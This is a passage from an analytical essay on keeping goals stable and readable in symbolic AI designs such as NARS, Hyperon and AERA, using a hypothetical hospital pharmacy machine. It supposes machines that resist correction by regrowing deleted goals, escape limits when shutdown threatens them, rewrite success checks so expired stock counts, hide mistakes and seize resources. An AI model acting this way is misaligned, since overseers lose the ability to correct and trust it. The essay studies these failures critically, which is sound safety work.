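Nobody appears to have published a test of Wang's proposal on a NARS. The nearest experiments use Soar agents that learn tasks from a person's instructions. *A Computational Model for Situated Task Learning with Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Kirk and Laird, 2016) describes a program that stores instructions in long-term memory and interprets them as it performs the task. Carrying them out turns them into procedural knowledge that it can use next time. *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning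 of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated office robot that gets knowledge from a language model as well as from human instruction, its own search and its surroundings.

Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, had the language model propose the goals and a person confirm them. Their method, STARS, works as follows:

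1. The user names a task, such as "tidy kitchen", and its main subtasks.
2. For each object, the agent asks GPT-3 for a goal and receives many candidates. One might be that the mug is in the cupboard and the cupboard is closed.
3. Before acting, the agent checks whether it can interpret each candidate, see the objects mentioned and do what the goal requires. If it finds a problem, it tells the language model, for instance that it cannot see a cabinet, and asks again.
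4. GPT-4 picks the most reasonable of the remaining candidates.
5. In runs with oversight, the user answers yes or no. After a no, the agent offers another candidate, and if the user rejects them all, the user states the goal.
6. Soar plans how to reach the goal and stores what it learns for future use.

The baseline method used prompts built from templates and ranked the replies by probability, without checking or repairing them.

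| | Tidy kitchen (35 objects) | Store groceries (15) | Organise office (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed by baseline alone | 52.5% | 66.7% | 35.7% |
| Completed by STARS alone | 77.5% | 94.4% | 92.9% |
| Completed by either method with a person | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Instructions from the person, baseline | 92 (403 words) | 29 (92 words) | 41 (184 words) |
| Instructions from the person, STARS | 65 (127 words) | 22 (44 words) | 22 (60 words) |

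Some of these instructions, 14 in the kitchen and six in each of the other tasks, only assigned the work. Without them, the user intervened 51 times in the kitchen and 16 times in each of the others. The interventions in the kitchen and grocery tasks averaged exactly one word, which is consistent with the user only saying yes or no. The user accepted 69% of the proposed goals in the kitchen, 94% for the groceries and 73% in the office. When the user later assigned the same tasks again, the agent completed them all after a single two-word instruction, without the language model or any further confirmation.

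Checking the goals before acting made a large difference. In the kitchen, more than 70% of the language model's replies would have failed if the robot had tried them, and only 13% suited both the robot and the user. With STARS, every goal the robot used there was at least reasonable. The remaining problems mainly involved context and preference. When the researchers told GPT-4 that dishes on the table were dirty, along with a few similar facts, completion without oversight rose to 92.5%. But some households keep cereal in the cupboard and others in the pantry, so the robot still has to ask where it goes.

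All of this took place in a simulator, and the figures come from one run per condition. However, completion rates had a standard deviation of only about two percentage points across ten runs of STARS without oversight.

Later work has moved slowly. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a plan for a language model to translate between human language and a Soar agent's symbols and to supply common sense, but the project had done little to integrate the model with the agent. *Towards a cognitive architecture to enable natural language interaction* (2025) found that existing architectures are not yet good enough, particularly at language, for a robot and a person to work out a task together.

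### A task goal and a value

Kirk and colleagues showed that a Soar agent can learn dozens of task goals, and that a person can veto each one before the robot acts on it. A goal such as "the mug is in the cupboard" describes a state that anyone can check. They did not test whether the agent could learn a value, which has to guide behaviour in situations the teacher never mentioned.

The user wanted mugs from the table to go in the dishwasher or the sink, and mugs from the dish rack to go in the cupboard. Mugs on the table were assumed to be dirty, but the agent couldn't tell a clean mug from a dirty one, so it learned where to put them without learning why. If someone laid the table with clean mugs before breakfast, the agent would presumably take them to the dishwasher. It probably wouldn't ask first, because the user had already confirmed the goal.

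To test whether a machine has learned a value, researchers would have to teach the value in some settings and examine the machine in others where the taught answers no longer help. A pharmacist could use examples about cancelled orders to teach the machine not to solve its own shortages in ways that harm other departments, and then see whether it takes over a ward's refrigerator without asking. Kirk and colleagues mention separate work on agents that follow instructions while respecting laws and social norms, partly to guard against harmful requests from malicious users. No published experiment appears to show a Soar agent applying a taught value in a new kind of situation.

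### Whether upbringing needs instincts

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modelled on the human brain, argues in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* that a good upbringing is not enough to give an AI good values. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes, sometimes with gruesome results. Byrnes thinks human values come from innate social drives combined with life experience, so an AI's designer would have to supply the drives. Byrnes quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that kind parents would make an AI kind only if it were designed to respond to kindness that way, and that this would be harder to build than unconditional niceness.

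Byrnes's objection concerns systems that learn from a reward function. It is weaker for NARS because a teacher can enter a goal directly, which nobody can do with a wolf. But it still applies to everything the teacher doesn't enter. A nurse's disappointment affects the machine only if it threatens one of the machine's existing goals. The hospital could enter "staff approve of what the machine does" as an original goal, but then the machine would have a reason to do anything that wins approval, including hiding its mistakes.

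In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri takes the opposite view, that the training data and procedure matter more than the underlying machinery if an AI is capable enough. A commenter on the essay objects that an environment is not training data until someone specifies how situations turn into rewards or losses. Viteri and Byrnes disagree partly about labels, since Viteri counts the training procedure as nurture, while Byrnes counts the reward function as part of an AI's innate disposition.

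Upbringing can also fail in people, who do have social drives. Byrnes observes that parents often shape their children's behaviour at home, but the children may move to a distant city as adults and find that other habits and beliefs suit them better. Byrnes therefore suggests, as a starting point, mostly ignoring the childhood environment of an AI that keeps learning. But Byrnes adds that people from different cultures do keep different ideas of a good life, and that an AI might do something irreversible, or fix its early desires in place, before later experience could change those desires. Early lessons might last longer in NARS than Byrnes's starting point implies, because revision keeps the evidence from them unless the system forgets it.

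Wang's comparison with parents is less reassuring when the AI system is more powerful than the people teaching it. Most people who turn out badly can do only limited damage, partly because others of similar ability can stop them. Byrnes sees no obvious link between intelligence and good motives in people, and would hesitate to assume that any such link holds far beyond the human range. Even if a very capable AI system turned out badly no more often than a child does, each failure could do much more harm.

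### Testing on copies

Wang points out that people can copy an educated system's memory into another system, which can then skip its education. Unlike parents, teachers of machines could also save the memory before each lesson, restore it if the lesson has bad effects, and test copies of the educated system where mistakes would hurt nobody. A reader's comment under *No easy guarantees about what we’ll get with social-instinct AGIs*, part of Byrnes's essay, applies the same idea to innate drives, which researchers can't experiment on in people but could vary in simulated agents to see the effects. The Future of Life Institute describes EXPAI, a project in which Steunebrink wants to grow an agent "from baby beginnings". Researchers would teach and test it in complex, unforeseen environments rather than rely only on a mathematical proof.

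Testing copies of the system allows far more tests than any school could run. If 300 copies each take a randomly chosen test of one kind and none fails, the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate on that kind of test is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. With OpenNARS, even repeating the same test is informative, because the system selects from memory partly at random.

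Byrnes doubts that such tests would be enough on their own. In NARS, they would apply only to the memory as it was when someone copied it, and the original would keep learning. The hospital could make a new copy every month and repeat the tests. That might reveal a change in the machine's goals before it did any damage, but only if the tests covered that change. For example, a machine could pass every question about insulin and vaccines and still take over the ward's refrigerator if nobody had tested for that.

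## Keeping goals stable when the system rewrites itself

Tests on copies of the pharmacy machine are informative only if the machine keeps working roughly as the copies did. In NARS the inference rules hardly change, so a tester mainly has to worry about changes in memory. Other designs let the system rewrite its rules as well. OpenCog Hyperon keeps programs in the same graph as beliefs and goals, so a machine built on it could edit the program that ranks its goals as easily as it could edit a belief about eye drops.

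### Why a stored goal is not enough

Suppose a Hyperon version of the pharmacy machine has the goal "keep at least 40 usable vials of insulin" and a short program that counts usable vials by checking their expiry dates. To save time, the machine replaces this program with a faster one that counts every vial on the shelf. A technician who inspected the stored goal would find it exactly as the hospital wrote it, but the machine would now treat 40 expired vials as meeting it.

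*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) classifies self-modifications by depth. A change can affect a local rule, such as which supplier to contact first, or a mechanism that controls the rules, such as the one that allocates processing time. The deepest changes alter the criterion the system uses to evaluate results. The new counting program arguably belongs with these, because it alters what counts as success. The paper treats depth separately from whether the system represents what it is changing, so a system can alter its own criterion without representing it. A ban on editing goals would not have stopped the pharmacy machine, because it never edited a goal.

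The paper also distinguishes a system's access to its own parts from an outsider's ability to inspect them. A system may therefore be able to rewrite parts of itself that its overseers cannot read.

### GOLEM

An obvious safeguard is to check each change against the original goal before making it. In *GOLEM*, Goertzel (2014) describes the Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture, which does this and which designers could wrap around many kinds of AGI system. The architecture makes a change only if it predicts that the changed system would achieve the original goal better than the present one. A specialised AI program estimates the probabilities.

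GOLEM would reject the new counting program if the estimator tracked expiry dates itself, but might approve it if the estimator relied on the machine's own stock count, which would show 40 vials. The estimator also has to be very accurate when the system proposes many changes. If the machine considered 1,000 slightly harmful changes and the estimator mistook 1% of them for improvements, GOLEM would adopt about ten harmful changes.

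GOLEM is meant to be steadfast, which means that it either keeps pursuing its original goals or stops acting altogether. Stopping is a good way to fail for a machine that could do great damage by acting, but in a pharmacy it would mean that nobody ordered insulin until someone noticed. Goertzel's argument that the design may preserve its goals while radically improving its intelligence is informal, and much weaker than a proof. GOLEM would also preserve any mistake in the original goal, for example if the hospital had left out the word "usable".

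### Goals about goals

Ten years later, Goertzel had come to doubt that fixed parts could constrain a system with human-level or greater intelligence. The adaptable parts would often find ways around the fixed ones, and the system might persuade or bribe people, or other AI systems, to change the parts it could not change itself. Using one AI to guard another helps only if the guard has suitable motives. These objections also apply to GOLEM, to the extent that it depends on a fixed original goal.

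The paper, from December 2024, instead proposes metagoals, which are goals about how the system's other goals may change. A goal-stability metagoal is meant to make those goals settle. A metagoal for moderated goal evolution lets them keep changing, but only at a modest pace.

In the simplest version of goal stability, the system compares its goals at regular intervals. Let G(t) be its goals at time t, N the length of the interval, and d a measure of the distance between two sets of goals. The metagoal is to modify itself so that

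d(G(t+N), G(t)) < q·d(G(t), G(t−N)), with q below 1.

Each change in the goals must be less than q times the previous one. With q = 0.8 and weekly intervals, goals that moved by one unit this week must move by less than 0.8 units next week and less than 0.64 the week after.

To argue that such a system reaches an equilibrium, Goertzel turns to the Contraction Mapping Theorem, a standard result in mathematics. Let F be the operation that takes the system's whole state, including its goals, to its state one cycle later. F is a contraction if, for any two states x and y,

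d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ q·d(x, y), with q below 1.

This means that one cycle shrinks the distance between any two possible states to at most q times what it was. The theorem says that, in a suitable space, repeated cycles then lead to a single fixed point, a state that F leaves unchanged. Because the system and its surroundings are partly random, Goertzel applies the condition to probability distributions over states and requires it only on average. The goals would then keep fluctuating slightly.

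### When drift has a ceiling

Suppose that the fixed point is the set of goals the hospital intended, and that the machine's distance from it can be measured. In each cycle, repair multiplies this distance by 0.8, and then a self-modification adds 0.1. If the distance starts at zero, it grows to 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244, but stays below 0.5, where repair would remove as much as the next change adds. In general, the ceiling is the amount added divided by 1 − q, where q is the factor by which repair multiplies the distance (0.8 here).

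The table compares this machine with two others. All three add 0.1 with each change.

| Changes made | Repair shrinks distance to 0.8 | Repair shrinks distance to 0.98 | Repair removes at most 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 4.34 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 20.08 |

In the last column, repair is always weaker than damage, so the machine's distance from the intended goals grows without limit. After ten changes, however, it is still closer to those goals than either of the other machines. A hospital that chose among the three after a short trial would probably pick this one. To avoid that, it would have to measure both the distance and how the strength of repair changes as the distance grows.

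### What the argument assumes

That example simply assumed that the fixed point was the hospital's intended goals. Goertzel's metagoal limits the size of successive changes, but doesn't directly limit how far the goals end up from where they started. If the first change moves the goals by one unit and each later change is just under 0.8 times the size of the one before, changes in the same direction can leave the goals settled almost five units from the originals.

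Another difficulty with the contraction condition is that starting goals have no lasting effect. If F brings every pair of states closer together, a machine that starts with the goal of stocking insulin and one that starts with the goal of keeping the refrigerator empty will end up in the same equilibrium. A machine that never changed its goals would be perfectly stable, but its F would not be a contraction, because two such machines with different goals would stay just as far apart. The theorem does not show that the equilibrium is where people want it, so an overseer needs a separate reason to think so.

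The theorem is proven, but its application to AI systems is not. Goertzel calls his treatment semi-formal, with proofs only roughly sketched. He argues in words for the crucial step, which is that if the system pursues this metagoal, F is a contraction on average. This step requires that the system put enough effort into the metagoal, that random events not push states apart faster than the metagoal draws them together, and that behaviour change fairly smoothly as the state changes.

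Goertzel lists seven ways the argument could fail, including rare extreme events, several competing equilibria, self-modifications outside the metagoal's scope that gradually weaken it, and a badly chosen measure of distance. For example, if d compared only the wording of goals, the distance between the pharmacy machine's goals before and after it rewrote its counting program would be zero.

More flexible versions let the system revise the metagoal and even the measure d. The system uses the old measure to assess how far the new one has moved, which prevents a sudden switch to a measure that makes large changes look small. This does not obviously prevent the system from reaching such a measure in many small steps. For the analysis, Goertzel imagines a fixed "super-metric" that the system never uses, and suggests that the conditions on d would carry over to it.

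### A speed limit on change

Permanently fixing a system's goals is a problem if people chose them badly or circumstances change. Moderated goal evolution instead lets the goals change but limits how fast. One version limits the distance the goals can move in each interval to k. This gives people time to react but does not keep the goals near their starting point. If k is 0.1 units a week and every change goes in the same direction, the goals can move 5.2 units in a year.

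The argument for this version uses constructive approximations to Schauder's theorem, which guarantees that a fixed point exists under certain conditions but not that it is unique. There are three conditions here: small changes in the goals must lead to small changes in the probabilities of different behaviours, a blend of two workable states must also be workable, and the range of states the system might reach must be limited. Goertzel makes these conditions part of the metagoal and has the system search for self-modifications that satisfy them, perhaps by simulating many variants of itself.

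This search takes far more computing power than a system under AIKR can spare. Goertzel expects early AGI systems to be short of resources too, and thinks the step-by-step contraction methods would suit them better. The search has a useful side effect. A system that has to predict its own variants has a reason to stay simple enough to analyze itself, though a technician might still not understand it.

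Goertzel also suggests a hybrid metagoal that chooses between stability and moderated evolution depending on circumstances. If the system's survival or growth seemed impossible under either, it could set both aside and try "more adventurous self-modification". This exception is alarming for an overseer, because a hospital that decided to shut down the pharmacy machine would threaten the machine's survival, and could thereby release it from the limits on changing its goals.

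### Goals that grow back

Metagoals govern the changes a system chooses. Its goals can also change through forgetting, faulty memory or interference. In July 2026, Goertzel, in *Goals That Grow Back*, extended the approach to this kind of damage and distinguished three grades of having a goal:

- A goal is stored if a statement of it exists somewhere in the system.
- It is stable if the system's deliberate self-modifications are constrained so that they do not drift away from it.
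- It is possessed if the system's ordinary processes rebuild it after damage.

The test for whether a system possesses a goal is to delete the sentence that states it. If the system possesses the goal, the goal returns in roughly equivalent form and controls the system's behaviour again. If only the words return, the system fails the test. Goertzel thinks most current AI systems would fail, because a language model given a goal in a prompt could as easily pursue the opposite goal if prompted to. But he thinks OmegaClaw agents, which are simplified relatives of Hyperon systems, can possess goals, because a goal they pursue spreads through their long-term memory.

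Goertzel illustrates the idea with cases of recovery from brain injury, including a woman who lost about 30% of her brain in a car crash and regained most of its functions. These cases make regrowth plausible in general, but they are weak evidence that a value would grow back unchanged, because they mainly concern abilities.

The theory uses a number, which Goertzel compares to a dial, to measure how far the system is from securely possessing the goal. At zero, the goal is fully connected to the rest of the system and controls its behaviour. The goal counts as possessed only if normal operation brings the number back down after damage, and if damage raises the number only in proportion to how large the damage is, so that minor damage never sends the system far off course.

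A goal's "regenerative depth" describes how much damage of various kinds it can survive. To measure it, researchers would make copies of the system in a sandbox and damage them in controlled ways. They might delete the goal's statement in one copy, erase some supporting memories in another, and cut the goal's links to action in a third, then measure how long each copy takes to recover. They could save some kinds of damage for later and check whether the earlier results predict their effects.

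Goertzel argues that a system needs a "gate" that checks deliberate changes and a "weave" of memories and connections from which a value can regrow. The weave keeps values from slowly eroding through ordinary wear, but a single self-modification can do more damage than the weave can repair, so the system also needs the gate. The gate should compare the disruption a change would cause with the repair that will follow, so it might allow a change in a healthy system and reject the same change in a damaged one.

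More time for repair between changes allows each change to be larger. In the earlier example, the ceiling on the distance was 0.5, with one round of repair for each change of 0.1. Two rounds shrink the distance to 0.64 of its value, so each change can add 0.18 under the same ceiling.

In Hyperon, each core value would have its own region of the graph, containing a statement of the value and everything needed to rebuild it. If the statement were missing, a repair rule would derive it again from the surviving memories. If the statement were there but no longer affected decisions, another rule would reconnect it. A standing query would count what was missing or disconnected, and this count would be the dial.

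Developers could also check mechanically whether the repair rules always rebuild the same value, whatever order they run in. If the pharmacy machine could rebuild either "keep 40 vials" or "keep 40 usable vials" from the same damage, the check would let an overseer find the ambiguity before it caused an accident. The query is narrower, and could read zero even after the machine had rewritten its counting program, because every item in the region would still be present and connected.

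Repairing a value takes processing time, and in Hyperon the repair rules compete for attention with everything else. An attacker could therefore weaken a value without changing it directly, by depriving its repair rules of attention. Goertzel recommends guaranteeing these rules a minimum share of attention.

The essay omits the equations and proofs, which are in a longer technical paper of the same name. The essay also describes the experiments as future work, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of regenerative depth since.

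### When a person deletes the goal

Goertzel's test of whether a system really has a goal is to delete the sentence that states it and see whether the system restores it. A technician trying to remove a bad goal would also delete that sentence. If the pharmacy machine really had the goal of keeping free space in the refrigerator, the technician could delete the statement and find it restored the next morning. The greater the goal's regenerative depth, the more the technician would have to remove along with the statement.

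A milder form of this problem already exists in NARS. If someone deletes the derived goal of free space, the machine can derive it again from its beliefs and the next few requests for refrigerated products. An original goal such as "insulin in stock" was given from outside, so after deletion the machine can recover it only if it happens to derive it from some other goal. Deletion may therefore be more effective at removing the goals the hospital chose than the derived goals that drifted from them.

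Goertzel expects goals to change and objects only to changes that are accidental, unpredictable or unsupervised. That leaves room for people to correct the system through the gate. But the essay lists "quiet tampering" alongside forgetting and corrupted data as damage that a system should recover from, and it gives no test for distinguishing a technician's deletion from tampering.

A reader's comment under Goertzel's essay points out that the mechanism does not distinguish damage from justified revision. The dial registers any movement away from the present goal, and the gate compares disruption with repair capacity without judging the content of the change. The reader concludes that a system with a deeply possessed value could treat correction as damage and restore the old goal. This seems right for the mechanism as the essay describes it. The gate could make matters worse, because it blocks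 large changes while the system is still recovering from damage, which may be when the hospital most needs to correct it.

One remedy would be to keep a signed record of the goals that authorised people have withdrawn, and have every repair rule check it before rebuilding anything. The machine would have to be unable to edit or forget this record. The record would also have to cover goals that are worded differently but have the same effect. Goertzel's theory counts a functionally equivalent goal as a successful recovery, so a ban on "free space in the refrigerator" is of little use if the machine can rebuild the goal as "keep the lower shelves empty".

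The technician could instead delete the whole region that supports the goal. Hyperon's explicit regions and repair rules would make that easier than searching an undivided memory. But the system might need some of those memories for other purposes. For example, the record that a delivery once failed because the refrigerator was full supports the unwanted goal, but it is also a good reason to plan deliveries carefully.

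A designer might also make acceptance of authorised corrections one of the values that the system restores if they are damaged. This could still fail if two repairs conflicted. Another reader raises this problem about systems with several values, where restoring one may damage others. The system would need a rule that accepting corrections takes precedence.

The sandbox could test whichever method designers chose. Researchers would damage the goal in one set of copies without authorisation and delete it from another set through the approved route. A good design would restore the goal in the first set and leave it deleted in the second, even after months of further learning. The test needs both sets because measuring regenerative depth alone would give the best score to a machine that nobody could correct.

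### AERA's fixed boundary

AERA's designers gave it no control over how its motivations are managed, which is the approach Goertzel rejects. Nivel and colleagues call the result bounded autonomy. The mission sets requirements and constraints, the architecture protects some parts from change, and limited time, memory and knowledge restrict everything else.

The system improves itself mostly by learning small models, which predict what will happen or how to bring something about, and dropping those that perform poorly. To do this purposefully, it needs a readable representation of its own structure. Its model of itself also lets it predict its own reactions and shift computing time to urgent goals.

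Replacing small models makes oversight easier because each change is limited, and an engineer could in principle log it and compare behaviour before and after. But many small replacements can add up. Suppose the pharmacy machine ran on AERA and had a protected constraint to keep insulin below 8 degrees. If it replaced its model of the refrigerator's temperature with one that was usually more accurate but wrong during power cuts, the constraint would remain intact but the insulin would spoil. This is the representation drift that Herd and colleagues describe.

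The boundary also leaves AERA some freedom over its mission. Nivel and colleagues want it to be able to postpone or discard some of its primary objectives when resources are scarce, and to redefine how it fulfils its mission when circumstances change unexpectedly. An overseer would need to know which objectives it may drop. For example, it might be reasonable for the system to stop updating stock records in a busy week, but not to stop keeping insulin cold.

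The AERA prototype learned to take part in real-time spoken and visual dialogue by observing people, which is good evidence that a system can build much of its own competence from a small seed. But learning to hold a conversation hardly tests Goertzel's objection, which concerns whether a much more capable system would find a way around its protected parts.

More recent self-modifying programs also have fixed parts, though sometimes for other reasons. In *Hyperagents* (2026), programs produce modified versions of themselves, which the system then evaluates. They can also modify the procedure that makes the modifications. In the main experiments, the programs cannot change the handwritten rule that chooses which of them become parents of the next versions. The researchers fixed this rule to isolate the effects of the other self-modifications. In separate preliminary experiments, the system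 improves this rule as well.

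## Whether a readable symbol means what the reader takes it to mean

Fixed boundaries and repair rules can keep a goal's wording intact. Suppose the pharmacy machine still has every goal the hospital gave it, including an anti-goal consisting of the single term "harm". A technician who reads it will assume that the machine avoids what people call harm. But what the machine avoids depends on what its memory connects to that term, and the word's English meaning doesn't affect those connections.

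### Renaming "harm"

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI programmers gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, then treated the names as evidence of what the programs did. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes McDermott's suggested remedy, which is to call the main loop G0034 and see whether anyone still believes that it implements part of understanding.

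The same test works on stored facts. The table shows a small set of facts as the hospital entered them, then with "harm" renamed, and finally with every term renamed.

| As entered | "Harm" renamed | Every term renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiled insulin is a kind of harm | Spoiled insulin is a kind of G0412 | G0398 is a kind of G0412 |
| A wrong dose is a kind of harm | A wrong dose is a kind of G0412 | G0399 is a kind of G0412 |
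| Harm is a kind of reportable event | G0412 is a kind of reportable event | G0412 is a kind of G0527 |
| Anti-goal: harm | Anti-goal: G0412 | Anti-goal: G0412 |

An overseer reading the middle column can tell that the machine avoids G0412 and that spoiled insulin and wrong doses are kinds of it. The overseer could reasonably guess that G0412 means "harm", "error" or "grounds for a complaint". These meanings differ over cases outside the store, such as a patient who has a bad reaction to the correct dose. An overseer reading the last column can tell only that the machine avoids something with two known kinds. G0398 and G0399 have exactly the same relations, so nobody could tell which is the insulin. *Truly Part of You* says of deleted English names that "they don't grow back".

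A NARS would behave the same way with all three versions, because its inference rules check whether two terms are identical, not their spelling. Most of what a reader learns from the first column therefore comes from knowing English.

McDermott was also suspicious of "is a". Paine (2009), in a review that shares the title *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* with McDermott's paper, notes that McDermott spent three pages on wishful uses of that link. "Is a" is also the basic relation in NARS, but here Wang has a good answer. Two properties define the relation: every term is a kind of itself, and if x is a kind of y and y is a kind of z, then x is a kind of z. The rules apply the relation in the same way whatever anyone calls it, but no built-in rule fixes the use of "harm" in this way.

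### Meaning as experienced relations

People usually give a formal language meaning by assigning each term to things in the world. In *Experience-Grounded Semantics*, Wang (2004) objects that people then know what a term means to them, but not what it means to the system, which may have no access to the assignment.

Under experience-grounded semantics, Wang's alternative, a term's meaning is its experienced relations with other terms. For a term T, these form two sets:

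- The extension of T contains everything the system knows to be a kind of T.
- The intension of T contains everything that the system knows T to be a kind of.

In the small store, the extension of "harm" is spoiled insulin and wrong doses, and its intension is reportable events. In a working system, truth-values make membership a matter of degree. A term that has never appeared in the system's experience has no meaning for it. In Wang's example, "bird" first gains meaning when the system is told that birds are animals, and it gains more as the system learns more.

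A term's meaning therefore differs between systems. If two hospitals gave their machines the same anti-goal, but one machine had learned about harm from nurses and the other from accountants, the machines would avoid different things. Wang accepts that a term may never mean the same to NARS as to a person, but points out that people communicate even though no two of them have identical concepts.

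A term's meaning in NARS also varies from one use to the next, because the system uses only some of the term's relations each time. *A General Theory of Intelligence* calls the relations in use the concept's "current meaning". Each concept can hold only a limited number of links, so NARS forgets some, which also changes the meaning. Wang expects some concepts to develop a fairly stable "core meaning", made up of a few beliefs that are useful in many situations, while others stay messy. A stable core would make the machine more predictable, but it would probably leave out rare kinds of harm.

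### The same goal a year later

Suppose the machine sometimes receives insulin with a gap in its temperature record, and can either send it to a ward or discard it. On the first day it has the anti-goal "harm" at (1.0; 0.90) and a belief at (1.0; 0.90) that sending such insulin leads to harm. It has no belief connecting discarded insulin with harm.

Over the year, staff use the word "harm" in two other ways. The hospital's incident form has a question about whether anyone came to harm, and nurses tick "no" unless they saw an injury during their shift. They tick "no" on three forms about doubtful insulin. The finance office records "harm to budget", which the import program shortens to "harm" in four entries about discarded stock. All seven entries have the default confidence of 0.9.

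| Belief | First day | A year later | Expected aversion, first day | Expected aversion, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending doubtful insulin leads to harm | (1.0; 0.90) | (0.25; 0.97) | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Discarding stock leads to harm | No evidence | (1.0; 0.97) | 0.50 | 0.94 |

The last two columns come from combining each belief with the anti-goal by the deduction rule, then applying the formula for expected desirability to the resulting aversion-value. A figure above 0.5 counts against the action. On the first day the machine has a reason not to send the insulin, and a year later it has a reason not to discard it, although the anti-goal is still the same word with the same two numbers.

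The nurses and the finance office each used the word "harm" correctly in their own sense. This is the representation drift that Herd and colleagues describe. Wang's semantics does not separate it from ordinary learning, because a change in what the machine believes about harm is also a change in what "harm" means to it. If the hospital discovered that a plastic in its syringes was toxic, the machine should start counting those syringes as harmful, and that update would have the same form as the bad updates.

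The shift can spread to other terms. For the idealised case in which every relation either holds fully or not at all, Wang counts the evidence for "S is a kind of P" as

w+ = |SE ∩ PE| + |SI ∩ PI| and w = |SE| + |PI|,

where E marks a term's extension and I its intension. Suppose the machine now knows four kinds of harm: wrong doses, discarded stock, broken vials and late fees. The last three are also kinds of cost. Costs belong to two categories, reportable events and finance matters, and harm belongs to the first. Leaving out each term's trivial relation to itself, w is 4 + 2 = 6 and w+ is 3 + 1 = 4, so the evidence supports "harm is a kind of cost" at (0.67; 0.86). If the machine also believes, at (1.0; 0.9), that savings can make up for a cost, it can conclude at (0.67; 0.51) that savings can make up for harm.

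### Concepts nobody named

NARS also forms its own terms by combining existing ones. For example, it might combine "refrigerated product" and "Friday order" into a compound that covers anything that is both. According to *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the system builds a compound only when doing so organises some experience better, and later experience determines whether the compound has lasting value.

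At first, the meaning of a compound term follows from its parts. As the system forms beliefs about the compound as a whole, these also shape its meaning, and Wang acknowledges that one can't always reduce them to the parts. Suppose the weekend pharmacist rarely checks orders. The machine might learn that refrigerated Friday orders go through without questions and draw no complaints. A technician would read "refrigerated Friday orders" as a type of product and a day of the week, while the machine used it much as a person would use "orders nobody checks". If the term were a code such as G0412, the technician would at least know that its meaning was unknown.

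A compound term can also contain other compound terms. After three rounds of joining terms in pairs, one term can have eight simple parts, and a reader who understands all eight may still not understand why the system groups them.

These concepts also affect how the machine describes new situations. Wang expects NARS to replace raw input with a description built mainly from concepts already in its memory, and accepts that this risks misunderstanding. A delivery note that arrived as six plain statements might appear in later reasoning as a single instance of a compound. An overseer would then have to look up what the compound currently means to follow the reasoning.

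### Byrnes's unlabelled world-model

Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to learn a "giant unlabeled world-model", a vast store of knowledge whose entries have no human names. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes accepts that people might be able to understand any given entry if they had enough time, but raises four problems for anyone who relies on this:

- Some entries may resist explanation, like the thousands of learned habits that make a salesperson charming.
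- If one entry takes careful study, millions of entries are out of reach.
- The system keeps learning, so people would have to keep pausing it to analyse it again.
- A more careless competitor that never paused its system would get ahead.

Byrnes is not writing about NARS or Hyperon, and NARS has an initial advantage because people enter many of its terms in their own vocabulary. An overseer can search for "insulin" to find the relevant entries without reading everything, and can understand individual entries more easily. But compounds have no human names, and a large store may contain far more of them than of the original terms. Continual learning is as much of a problem for NARS as for a brain-like system, because AIKR requires it. The fourth problem comes from competition between developers and would affect any design that has to stop for inspection.

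The argument applies more strongly to Hyperon. Its developers want a graph too large for people to realistically fill by hand, so the system would have to learn most of the content or import it from neural networks, whose internal parts aren't labeled.

Byrnes thinks it doesn't matter whether one unlabelled world-model is easier to understand than another, since all four problems would remain. That claim is too strong for a small system. If a pharmacy machine has a few thousand beliefs, mostly in the hospital's own terms, a more readable world-model may be enough to make inspection practical. Byrnes is probably right that readability would not amount to a safety plan for a system with knowledge as broad as a person's.

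*Research Agenda*, a proposal for building standalone world-models, is more hopeful. It aims for a model in a symbolic language, so that interpreting it would be like understanding a vast codebase and learning new physics from a textbook, without solving major philosophical problems. No one has built such a model. It may also lack some of the help that codebases and textbooks give their readers, because programmers usually choose names for other programmers to read, and textbook writers explain new terms using old ones.

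Hand-built knowledge stores could also help people interpret learned ones. *A better open-source human-legible world-model* describes a possible interface between readable concepts and the contents of a black box. A good knowledge graph would supply the concepts, but someone would still have to establish which concepts correspond to which parts of the black box's contents.

### Querying, sensing and defining

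The most direct reply to McDermott is that an overseer can query the store instead of relying on a term's name. If a term's relations are its meaning, a list of them gives the whole meaning. This works well in the pharmacy example, where a technician who asked what leads to harm would see doubtful insulin at 0.25 and discarded stock at 1.0, and would know that something had gone wrong.

A reader can query the system for a term's meaning, but each answer consists of more terms. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) calls this relational grounding, in which the meaning of a representation depends on its relations to others in the same system. If someone had replaced every term's name with a code, the query would return only codes. Wang responds to the charge of circularity by arguing that the relations come from the system's interaction with its environment and are not arbitrary. That may be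 enough for the terms to mean something to the machine, but an outside reader still has to know independently what some of them refer to. A query also returns the stored relations, while a particular decision may have used only a few of them.

Sensors and actions can supply some independent knowledge of what a term means. A technician looking for the term that stands for "refrigerator above 8 degrees" can warm the temperature probe by hand and see which term appears in the input, even if it is named G0733. *Truly Part of You* makes a similar point about people, that someone who has seen a beaver chew a log can recognise the next beaver whatever beavers are called.

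Wang considers NARS grounded even without such links, because what it reads or is told also counts as experience. If NARS could see, an image of the Mona Lisa would add to what "Mona Lisa" means to it, but would not fully determine that meaning. For an overseer, sensors help most with terms like "temperature" and "order", which can be tested against something physical. No sensor measures harm in general, and if the hospital connected the term to patients' blood sugar readings, these would miss any injury that leaves blood sugar normal.

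Designers can also define the concepts by hand. In a BDI agent whose rules never change, "harm" can be a fixed list of conditions. In NARS, experience can still change the meaning of a compound defined this way, because the definition is only one source of its meaning. Wang does allow mathematical statements to keep fixed meanings, so in the goal "keep at least 40 usable vials", the meaning of "usable" could change but the number would not.

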